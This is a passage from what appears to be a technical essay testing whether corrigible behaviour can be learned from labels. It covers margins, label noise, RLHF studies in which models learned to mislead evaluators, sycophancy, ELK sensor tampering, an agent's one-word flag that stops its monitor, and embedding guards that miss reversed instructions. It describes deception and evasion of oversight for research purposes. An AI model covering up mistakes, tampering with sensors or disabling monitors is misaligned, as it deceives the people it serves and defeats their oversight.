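More recent work has found the same kind of instability. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and tracked the path norm, a measure of the size of its weights. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, took the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1, while the error on new pictures hardly changed. Dividing by the margin did not remove the swings. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled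 Covariate Shift*, kept the CIFAR-10 classes but corrupted the test images so that they came from a different distribution. They found that a measure that works on clean images does not reliably work on corrupted ones.

The third premise is therefore well supported for a linear classifier with fixed features. But if developers train a whole network, a large measured margin is weak evidence that the network needed few examples or will do well on new ones.

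### Many separators and no metric

Christiano's corollary about quick learning relies on there being many separators, not on an *R* or a *g*. With a geometric margin, there would be many. If *u* separates the examples with margin *g*, every list of weights less than *g*/*R* away from *u* also separates them, because such a small change in the weights changes the result for each example by less than *g*.

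A distance between behaviors is also unnecessary if we assume something about how the learner chooses a function, for example that it draws functions at random from some pool until one fits all *n* labeled examples. A function that is wrong about more than 1% of cases fits them all with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about two in a billion for 2,000 examples. If one function in a million in the pool sorts every case correctly, the learner has at most a 0.2% chance of ending up with one that is wrong more than 1% of the time. If only one in a trillion does, about 3,400 examples give the same assurance. So "many" can be a tiny share of the pool, provided it isn't astronomically small. But ruling out rarer failures takes far more examples. With one correct function in a million, lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million would take about 20 million examples instead of 2,000.

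McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved general results of this kind. They hold for any set of functions and any probabilities assigned to those functions before the data arrive, so they don't require a metric on behaviors. For a neural network, the set could be all the functions it computes under random weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a bound of this type based on the chance that a network with random weights gets every training example right.

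Christiano's corollary needs an assumption of this kind about the share of classifiers in the pool that separate the two groups, and the assumption can fail even when the groups are disconnected. In the example of the broken vase and the report, the honest and dishonest cases are four distinct points, but no linear classifier can separate the honest ones from the dishonest ones until the learner has the product of the two variables as a feature.

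There is some evidence that counting separators is a better guide than measuring margins. Zhang and Louis found that a bound based on random weights correctly ranked three image collections by difficulty and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. However, they computed the bound with an approximation that leaves out feature learning, in which a network builds new features during training.

That omission matters here because the features come from the world model and the predicted ratings, where Christiano expects "almost all of the work" to lie. To tell whether a report matches the facts, the learner has to know what happened to the vase and what the robot's words mean. Excluding badly rated behavior, such as the weak cover-up, also removes the cases nearest the boundary, which raises *g*. Once the learner has the world model and the predicted ratings, a handful of labels may be enough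 to train the classifier.

The perceptron theorem covers only the number of labels needed once the learner has the right features. It doesn't include the work of building those features, and it gives no reason to expect that a learner will build them. A network trained on a lot of human writing may already have them, which would also explain how it could learn from small sets of labeled examples. Such a network could also predict which lies the owner will believe, since it needs that prediction to tell the weak cover-up from the elaborate one. The knowledge that makes corrigible behavior easy to recognize is therefore also useful for deceiving people.

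## How much label error a margin can absorb

The perceptron's limit on mistakes, (*R*/*g*)², assumes that every label is right. Suppose two people read the same account of a broken vase, and one labels it corrigible while the other labels it incorrigible. No classifier can match both labels, so the examples have no separator and the limit doesn't apply. The claim that a margin absorbs label errors therefore needs a separate argument, and how much error it can absorb depends on whether the errors are random.

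### Random errors and what they cost

With random label noise, each label is wrong with some probability *e*, regardless of the example. Suppose *e* is below one half, and many people label one account whose correct label is +1. The average of their labels tends toward (1 − *e*) − *e*, or 1 − 2*e*. Without errors it would be 1, so the errors multiply the signal by 1 − 2*e*. Chance moves the average of *n* labels up or down by about 1/√*n*. To keep this fluctuation the same size relative to the weaker signal, *n* has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

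A learner usually gets only one label for each account, but Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, found the same factor, 1 − 2*e*, for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of rules. Suppose a rule misclassifies a fraction *d* of cases. It disagrees with the label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability *d*(1 − *e*), or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *d*)*e*. The total probability of disagreement is *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*). The correct rule disagrees with only a fraction *e* of the labels, so with enough examples the learner can find a good rule by picking the one with the fewest disagreements.

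With a list of a million rules and no label errors, about 1,840 examples give a 99% chance of finding a rule that is wrong in at most 1% of cases. The last column of the table multiplies the 1,840 examples by the growth factor, as a rough guide.

| Wrong labels | Remaining signal | Growth in examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,840 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2,900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5,100 |
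| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 11,500 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 184,000 |

This helps the argument, because a team whose members mislabel one account in ten at random needs less than twice as many accounts as it would with correct labels. But the derivation doesn't use the margin. The errors cancel because they are independent and in the minority. At most, a wide margin lowers the number of examples needed before multiplying by the factor for label errors.

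The rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can also be hard to find. Angluin and Laird proved that finding it is NP-complete even when each rule is just a list of required features, so no known efficient method always works. Practical training procedures instead minimize something easier to compute.

### A margin that doesn't protect the learner

Boosting combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss, which penalizes a wrong answer at least in proportion to the classifier's confidence in it. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that for a broad class of such losses and any rate of random label noise between zero and one half, there is a set of four examples that a linear classifier separates with a margin, but the algorithm trained on the noisy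 labels misclassifies two of them.

Suppose their construction uses the examples (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25) and two copies of (0.05, −0.05), all with the correct label +1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right, with a margin of 0.05. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost gives each example a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and a loss of *e*^(−*ys*), where *y* is the label and *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. Without noise, it could keep raising *w*₁ to make every score more positive. If 10% of the labels are wrong, however, each mislabeled copy of (1, 0) has a loss of *e*^(*w*₁). Because a large *w*₁ would make this loss very high, the algorithm raises *w*₂ instead to improve the score of (0.05, 0.25). The total loss is lowest when *w*₁ is about 1.27 and *w*₂ is about 2.01. These weights give (0.05, −0.05) a score of −0.037, so the algorithm gets both copies wrong,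 although 90% of their labels are right. More data doesn't help, because it doesn't move the minimum.

The damage comes from mislabeling the example farthest from the boundary. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that a wrong label gives such an example a large negative margin, and AdaBoost's loss grows exponentially with the size of that margin. A loss that grows only linearly is more robust, but Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it too.

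Long and Servedio's result is limited because they tailor their examples to the loss function and the noise rate. They also point to other boosting algorithms that do tolerate random noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to linear separators rather than to the loss function or the algorithm. A classifier flexible enough to score each point separately would give (0.05, −0.05) a positive score, since nine in ten of that point's labels are positive. Deep networks have much of this flexibility, but the theorems about margins work best for linear classifiers on fixed features, which lack it.

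### Experiments with noisy labels

Image networks can learn despite a large number of random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled handwritten digit. A network trained on this mixture still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

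These figures are less extreme than they look, because the tasks had ten classes. A random label is correct one time in ten, so the correct digit was still the most common label, with about 11 of every 101, while each wrong digit had about ten. With only two classes, the same mixture would have 50.5% correct labels, and the factor from the table would be about 10,000. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain deep classifiers approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes. That threshold is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a choice between corrigible and incorrigible.

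The amount of data needed also fits the simple formula. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23, close to the factor of about 21 that the formula predicts.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried skewing the wrong labels toward particular digits, and training still worked as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin. But their noise never depended on the image, so a sloppy 4 that looks like a 9 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear 4.

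Language models learn from a different kind of label, a judgment by a person or another model about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report that roughly 20% to 40% of these preferences disagree with a more reliable judgment, such as an expert's. To measure the effect of these errors, they trained a small language model on summaries and dialogues, used a larger model's scores as the truth, and added errors at different rates. They then counted how often the model's answers beat those it gave before this training.

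Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The formula predicts this steep loss near 50%. At 45% noise, the model still won more than half of the comparisons, so even very noisy preferences were better than none.

Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise made little difference, but they only tried three types. In the first, each preference flips with a fixed probability. In the second, errors are more likely when the two answers are close in quality. In the third, the judge scores each answer with a random error. In all three, the judge is still more likely to prefer the better answer in any pair. The experiments therefore didn't test what happens when most judges prefer a certain kind of bad answer.

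More recent work has begun to treat errors as dependent on the example. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of an error as depending on the content and on how the two answers relate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier defenses for training on a fixed set of preferences mostly address random noise. It describes attacks that flip a small, carefully chosen subset of preferences to steer a model toward a behavior the attacker wants.

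### When the errors fall on successful concealment

Overseers are most likely to mislabel the cases where a system has fooled them. This is systematic label error, in which the wrong labels are concentrated in a particular kind of example, and it can cause a learner to fail even when most labels are right.

Angluin and Laird give a small example in which one case makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, but a rule that is wrong only about the rarer case disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that minimizes disagreements will therefore pick the wrong rule.

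The problem is worse for household robots. Suppose overseers label 1,000 accounts of what robots did after an accident. In 100 of these, the robot bought a replacement vase and lied consistently, and the overseers approve 80 of them. They mislabel a random 5% of the other 900 accounts, or 45. The correct rule conflicts with 45 + 80 = 125 labels. A rule that approves successful cover-ups but is otherwise correct conflicts with only 45 + 20 = 65.

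Overall, 12.5% of the labels are wrong. If these errors were random, the learner would need about 1.8 times as many examples. But 80% of the labels on successful cover-ups are wrong, so the signal for those cases is 1 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.6, and the negative sign means it favors the wrong answer. More data therefore makes the learner more likely to learn the wrong boundary. If it goes by the majority of the labels on such cases, its chance of being right is 20% with one label, about 1% with 11, and less than one in a billion with 101.

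The errors are also hard to detect in the data. Angluin and Laird estimate the noise rate from the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels. Here that estimate would be 6.5%, about half the true rate.

A wide gap between successful cover-ups and everything else would make matters worse, because the learner could easily treat the cover-ups as a separate group and fit their mostly wrong labels. It might do better if it grouped them with lies that people discovered. Suppose 300 of the other 900 accounts describe such lies, and overseers label 285 of them correctly. With the 20 correct labels on the 100 successful cover-ups, 305 of the 400 labels would be correct, so a learner that treats all false reports alike would reject the cover-ups too. But it could still remove 60 disagreements with the labels by splitting the group, and that number would grow with more data.

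This grouping isn't available in Christiano's argument, because setting aside badly rated behavior also removes the lies that the overseer discovered. If her ratings were also the labels, all the remaining incorrigible behavior would be mislabeled.

The tolerance for error would be far lower still if an opponent could choose which examples to corrupt. Angluin and Laird cite a result of Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate of 1% if an opponent controls 1% or more of the examples. A robot that hides accidents has less power than such an opponent because it cannot write the labels itself. But if it searches for cover-ups its owner will approve, it too is selecting cases in which she is wrong, so the mild effect of random noise is not a reliable estimate of the harm.

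### Models that learned to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could produce such errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to predict human judgments and then trains another to score well by those predictions. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

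People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more often correct. The table shows how often people judged the model's outputs correct before and after training, on problems that it got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
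| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In both question tasks, the share rose above one half. Most labels on these wrong answers would then be wrong, so collecting more labels would reinforce the error. For programs, the share stayed just below one half, but the multiplier on the number of examples needed would rise from about 6 to nearly 600.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they weren't simply being lazy. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models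 were correct more often and misled people far less when they were wrong.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll), a later attempt to reproduce part of this result, raises serious doubts about its size. It found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, and that the model answering the questions was given a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. That model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the easiest way to raise its reward was to make its answers sound convincing.

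Chandna and colleagues repaired both faults in the setting with general preferences, used a newer language model, and had it reason in steps. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the model earning more reward while getting worse at the task. When they removed the passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness. The missing passages therefore explain why the model learned so little, but they don't fully explain the original result. The researchers tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

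*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* gives a fuller account of the dispute, including a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time cannot check long texts either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about what can happen when the judge cannot check the facts, like the owner who comes home to a replacement vase.

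Other findings suggest that evaluators' errors do follow patterns. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic preference data analyzed by Sharma and colleagues, evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the prompt implies, so it can occur only on prompts that imply one.

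*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of its answers that got the top satisfaction rating increased greatly, to more than 80%. But on one set of test questions, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements after RLHF.

### Where better labels could come from

Developers could make overseers harder to fool by giving them more time, better tools or help from other AI systems. In the robot example, this would have to bring the approval rate for successful cover-ups from 80% to below 50%, and preferably well below. At 45%, the learner would need 100 times as many examples of successful cover-ups as with perfect labels, compared with about six times as many at 30%. The overseers would also have to keep up as the system improves, because it may learn new ways to deceive them, such as paying in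 cash when it can no longer hide a receipt.

Discarding labels that the judge is unsure about is an easier remedy, and Gao and colleagues found that it helped with some types of random noise. It is less promising when concealment succeeds. In the question task, Wen and colleagues found that training led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence, and a confidence filter would keep those labels.

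Developers could also wait and label with hindsight. Suppose owners eventually discover some of the cover-ups and correct their labels, and that every cover-up is equally likely to be discovered. If they discover 40%, the number of wrong labels falls from 80 to 48 in 100. A slight majority of the labels is then correct, but the learner still needs 625 times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. If they discover 60%, the number of wrong labels falls to 32 in 100, and the learner needs less than 8 times as many examples. Labeling with hindsight therefore requires good records and a high rate of discovery, and the cover-ups people discover must resemble the ones they miss. If people can use receipts to discover every cover-up involving a card purchase but none involving cash, the learner may learn from the corrected labels that only the cash purchases are acceptable.

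Finally, developers could stage accidents. Someone who breaks the vase on purpose knows what happened and can label the robot's report correctly, however convincing it is. In the example above, 80 of the 100 cover-ups have wrong labels, so adding 61 correctly labeled cover-ups of staged accidents would put the right labels in the majority. This only works if the learner treats cover-ups of staged and real accidents as the same kind of case. If it can distinguish them, it can learn the correct labels for the staged cases and the wrong labels for the real ones.

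There is some evidence that deliberately created deception differs from the kind that arises in training. Earlier researchers trained a detector on a model's activations, and it almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues built an improved version and applied it to their own models, where it did little better than guessing. This is a single result, and an uncertain one because their models were trained in an unusual way. But it suggests that correct labels on staged cases may not be enough unless the real cases resemble the staged ones in whatever the network uses to tell examples apart.

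## Why a difference in concept can vanish in the network's input

Labeling every example correctly does not establish the second premise. The network may receive nearly or exactly the same numbers for two accidents that a person who knew the facts would judge quite differently.

### When a conceptual gap becomes an input gap

Let *s* be a situation, meaning everything that happened in the house, and let *E*(*s*) be the input the network receives about it. The encoding *E* depends on what developers record and how they turn it into numbers. The conceptual margin has no unit, but suppose that it did, and write *D*(*s*, *t*) for the conceptual distance between two situations. The margin carries over to the input if there is a constant *c* above zero such that

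‖*E*(*s*) − *E*(*t*)‖ ≥ *c* × *D*(*s*, *t*)

for every corrigible situation *s* and incorrigible situation *t*. If all such pairs are at least *m* apart in concept, their inputs are at least *cm* apart. A boundary halfway between the two groups then has a geometric margin of at least *cm*/2, though it may have to curve, in which case the perceptron theorem doesn't apply.

The worst pair determines *c*. If *c* is ten times smaller and nothing else changes, the upper bound on the perceptron's mistakes is 100 times higher. If even one corrigible situation produces the same input as an incorrigible one, *c* is zero. Christiano's examples give no reason to expect a *c* above zero, because they concern how an owner would rate the robot's conduct, not what anyone records about it.

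### Two houses, one report

In one house, the robot cleans without breaking anything and reports, "The living room is clean and everything is in its place." In another, it breaks the vase, secretly replaces it and sends the same report. The first report is honest and the second is part of a cover-up. If the network receives only the report, the distance between the two inputs is zero. Any function gives them the same answer, so more examples or a larger network won't help distinguish them.

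Suppose a few of these reports come from houses with a replacement vase, and somebody who knows the facts labels every report correctly. The most accurate classifier still approves every report, so its only errors are the cover-ups. The learner can't distinguish the correct labels on the cover-ups from random label noise, so a method that tolerates noise will fit the majority label instead.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem with a camera. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video they would like. One plan might keep a thief out. Another might replace the diamond with a fake or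 tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. If both plans lead to the same video, any classifier that sees only the video has to rate them equally, because the video doesn't show whether the real diamond is still there.

Another camera would distinguish some of these plans. But the system would then search for plans that look good on both, and it may find one that fools both. Christiano and colleagues favor using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

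*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests a holdout sensor, whose readings play no part in choosing the plan. If faking those readings would take any resources the planner could use for its own goal, it won't fake them. This probably catches tampering by the planner, but a thief who wants to fool the owner may fake the readings of every sensor. A reader of the post objected that even then, the readings may match only after the tampering, because the predictor used some earlier readings to predict it. In that case the full record does differ from one without tampering, but people don't know what signs to look for.

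### One flag in a command

An AI agent might maintain a company's servers by running scripts. A script may contain a flag, a short option that changes what a command does. In this example, "monitor=on" keeps a program running that lets people watch the agent, and "monitor=off" stops it. In a script of 40 words, the two versions differ by one word. Another safe script that does the same job with different tools might differ from the "monitor=on" version by 30 words. If we count changed words, the "monitor=on" version is closer to the script that stops the monitor than to the other safe script.

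The encoding can also place similar conduct far apart. A robot that admits to breaking a vase produces a sentence, while an agent that shuts down on request may leave only a list of stopped processes. Both are corrigible, but their records look nothing alike. The condition on *c* doesn't rule this out, because it sets a minimum distance between the groups but no maximum within them. A wide spread raises *R* in the perceptron's limit, and it can leave a new corrigible act far from every training example.

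*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of distance that avoids both problems. A distance is aligned with the correct labels if every example is closer to all examples of its own class than to any example of another class. With such a distance, developers would need only one corrigible and one incorrigible example, since they could label any new case by checking which of the two is closer. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. This fits Christiano's remark that people who could write down a suitable topology would probably be done.

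Using a distance that isn't aligned can do harm. Researchers often train image classifiers to keep the same answer when the pixels change slightly, which amounts to requiring a wide geometric margin in the input space. But Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct answer on 87% of the test images if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and for 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The network's answer matched the human judgment on only 12% of the 50 images.

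In a related test on images whose automatic edits had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks designed to resist small changes. Similarly, a classifier guaranteed to ignore any one-word change to a safe script will also approve the version that stops the monitor.

A network can ignore much larger differences too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier whose computation can run backward. They separated the final activations that determine its answer from the rest. They then combined those activations from one photograph with the remaining ones from another and ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it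 gave the first.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training objective, which doesn't encourage a network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough. To test this, they added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of new images without the pixel. In another network, a different training objective reduced the error rate on images without the pixel from 57% to 35%. A network trained on server scripts could likewise rely on the reviewer's name that safe scripts usually include, and ignore the monitor flag.

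### Negation in text embeddings

Developers often give a classifier an embedding of a text instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers from a separate model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Adding "not" can reverse an instruction but may barely change its embedding. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. On a larger set of sentences, eight models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for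 guessing.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The alarm goes off if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. The guard missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. It did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. Such changes also matter for an agent that must ask before it stops a monitor.

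A reversed instruction usually keeps most of its words, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, an original and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined distinct words, compared with about 6% for an original and a full rewrite. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best setups scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The tests were small, with ten pairs in each group, but they suggest that embeddings can represent negation, though differences in wording often mask it.

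The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" into sentences. On short Dutch descriptions of skills, the embeddings from a model trained on Dutch moved much further for the negation than for the article, and the two sets of distances overlapped little. Embeddings from FastText, an older model, moved less for the negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match text to audio, and found that negating a sound moved one model's embedding only 12% as far as replacing it with another sound.

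### Who gave the order

In the third case, a robot hears "Stop what you're doing" and replies "I won't stop." The refusal is incorrigible if the order came from the robot's owner, but it helps keep the owner in control if the order came from a burglar who wants the robot to stop calling the police. A transcript that contains only the order and the reply is the same in both situations, so the distance between the two inputs is again zero.

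Adding the speaker's name makes the inputs differ, but only by a word or two, and the name alone doesn't determine the label. The robot should obey the owner and refuse the burglar, so a linear classifier needs a feature that combines the speaker with the response, as it did with the broken vase and the report.

Embedding models are relatively bad at tracking who did what to whom. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models place a translation of a sentence closer to the original than to a version with one element of its meaning changed. No model got every case right. Negation was the easiest change to detect, and models did worse when the two parties to an action swapped roles, as when "the owner stopped the burglar" became "the burglar stopped the owner".

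### Adding context

Developers can add to the bare report in training. They can include the action history, which would show the purchase of a new vase, or the reasoning that the system wrote down before it acted. This fixes the first case if the added record differs between the two houses. It also supplies the missing fact in the third case, if a burglar can't just type the owner's name.

More context doesn't help in the second case, because the flag was already in the input. The extra text may even make the flag harder to find. Michail and colleagues found that accuracy was about 9% to 16% lower on longer texts than on single sentences, although they had changed only one sentence in each text.

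Written reasoning helps only if it reveals why the system acted. A system that writes its reasoning for a reader could leave out the deception, like the network that hides its deception from interpretability tools. The honest and dishonest records might then be identical again.

In the vault example, people already have the action history but can't follow it. The inputs are no longer at distance zero, but nobody can label them reliably. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what happened, much like the staged accidents described earlier. A classifier that copies what an observer would believe would get these cases wrong, but one that checks for every trick a person could devise would get them right and could still miss tampering based on physics that no person understands.

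### Computing better features

Another reply is that distances in the raw input matter little, because a network can compute better features from that input. It could pick out the monitor flag, ignore the rest of the script and turn a difference of one word into a large difference in its activations. It could also give a confession and a prompt shutdown similar activations. This would solve the second case and its converse. In the third case, the network could combine the speaker with the response, but only if the input identifies the speaker.

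Better features cannot fix the first case, because if *E*(*s*) = *E*(*t*), then *h*(*E*(*s*)) = *h*(*E*(*t*)) for every function *h*. The network can't use the missing fact until developers add it to the input.

If an embedding contains the difference, a little training can make the similarity score reflect it. Cao reweighted the numbers in each embedding when computing similarity, without changing the embedding model. With 200 training examples, this raised average accuracy on a hard negation test from 59% to 74%, where guessing would give 33%. Training the model itself further can raise accuracy more. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 models on distinguishing consistent statements from nearly identical contradictions, and the best scored 57%. After further training, a small model called MiniLM scored 97%.

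*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) gives a possible reason this works. In a model that matches text to images, adding "not" shifted the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score used the shift poorly.

These gains may not carry over to new material. Frias tried to repair the guard by accounting for shared words. Its accuracy, averaged over altered and faithful instructions, reached 75% on one collection but only 53% on a separately written one. Language models, which compute much richer features, can also mishandle negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

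Even when the right features are available, training may not lead the network to use them. If the predictor foresees tampering, its internal computation has to reflect this, even though the final video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training another part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions using that computation. They would train it on situations that people understand well enough to label.

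One possible reporter translates what the predictor has computed into an answer. Another computes what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both answer every training question correctly, so both separate the training examples, and their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person. If the labelers are fooled even once, the second reporter fits the training data better.

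## Whether the network's internal representation keeps the two groups apart

Developers pretrain a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing before they show it any labeled examples of corrigible behavior. This pretraining is the best reason to expect a margin in the representation even where the input has none. Suppose a servant in a story breaks a vase, buys another and says nothing to his employer. To predict the employer's reaction when she finds the receipt, the model has to track what happened, what she believes and who caused the difference between the two. A feature that represents this would also help it predict detective novels, audit reports and workplace disputes, so the model may well learn it during pretraining. Developers would then need labels only to pick out a feature the model already has.

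The input still has to contain the facts, but the argument now depends on how the two groups are arranged in the activations.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Work on image networks shows how much a good representation can help. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) took ResNet50, an image network already trained on 1,000 kinds of object, and gave it pictures of 1,000 new kinds, such as coatis and numbats, without changing its weights. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the network's activations for a few pictures of each kind to get two centers, then assigned every new picture to the nearer center.

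This rule was right 98.6% of the time with five pictures of each kind and 92.0% with one of each. The five-picture rule was right only about 66% of the time on the raw pixels and about 56% on the activations of an untrained network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pictures, labels and rule were the same in each comparison, so the improvement came entirely from the representation.

Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the error rate from the shape of the two classes. Suppose the new example is an account of a deceptive robot, and the learner has *m* labeled accounts of each kind. Leaving out some smaller terms, the signal-to-noise ratio is

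SNR = ½ (*S* + *B*/*m*) / √(1/(*Dm*) + *W*/*m* + *V*)

The error rate is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds this ratio. It is 50% at a ratio of 0, 16% at 1, 2.3% at 2 and 0.13% at 3. The other symbols describe the geometry:

- *S* is the signal, the squared distance between the two centers divided by the squared spread of the new example's class. The spread is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a class's examples from their center.
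- *B* is the bias, the squared spread of the other class divided by that of the new example's class, minus 1. It is zero if both classes have the same spread.
- *D* is the dimension, the effective number of directions in which the class varies. A class that varies equally in 25 directions has a dimension of 25, and one that varies almost entirely in one direction has a dimension close to 1.
- *V* measures how much the new example's class varies along the line joining the centers, and *W* does the same for the other class. If both spreads are equal, each is *S* times the share of the class's variance that lies along this line.

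Suppose honest and deceptive accounts both have a spread of 10, their centers are 8 apart, and each class varies in 25 directions but not along the line between the centers. Then *S* = 64/100 = 0.64, and *B*, *V* and *W* are zero. With one example per class, the ratio is 0.32/√0.04 = 1.6, so the error rate is 5.5%. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Geometry | One example of each | Four of each | Unlimited |
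|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.5% | 0.07% | 0 |
| Centers 4 apart instead of 8 | 34% | 21% | 0 |
| 4 dimensions instead of 25 | 26% | 10% | 0 |
| 4% of the variance along the line between the centers | 14% | 5.9% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the centers are closer to each other than a typical example is to its own center, yet one example of each kind is nearly enough to tell the groups apart, because the representation has many dimensions. The learner compares a new account's distances to two labeled ones. With few dimensions, these distances depend heavily on which accounts the learner happened to receive. They vary much less with many dimensions, so the learner can detect even a modest gap between the centers.

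The last row never reaches zero because *V* isn't divided by *m*. More examples locate the centers more precisely, but they don't stop new accounts from varying toward the wrong side. Sorscher and colleagues note that a better linear classifier could tilt its boundary to avoid some of these errors, though it has little advantage with very few examples.

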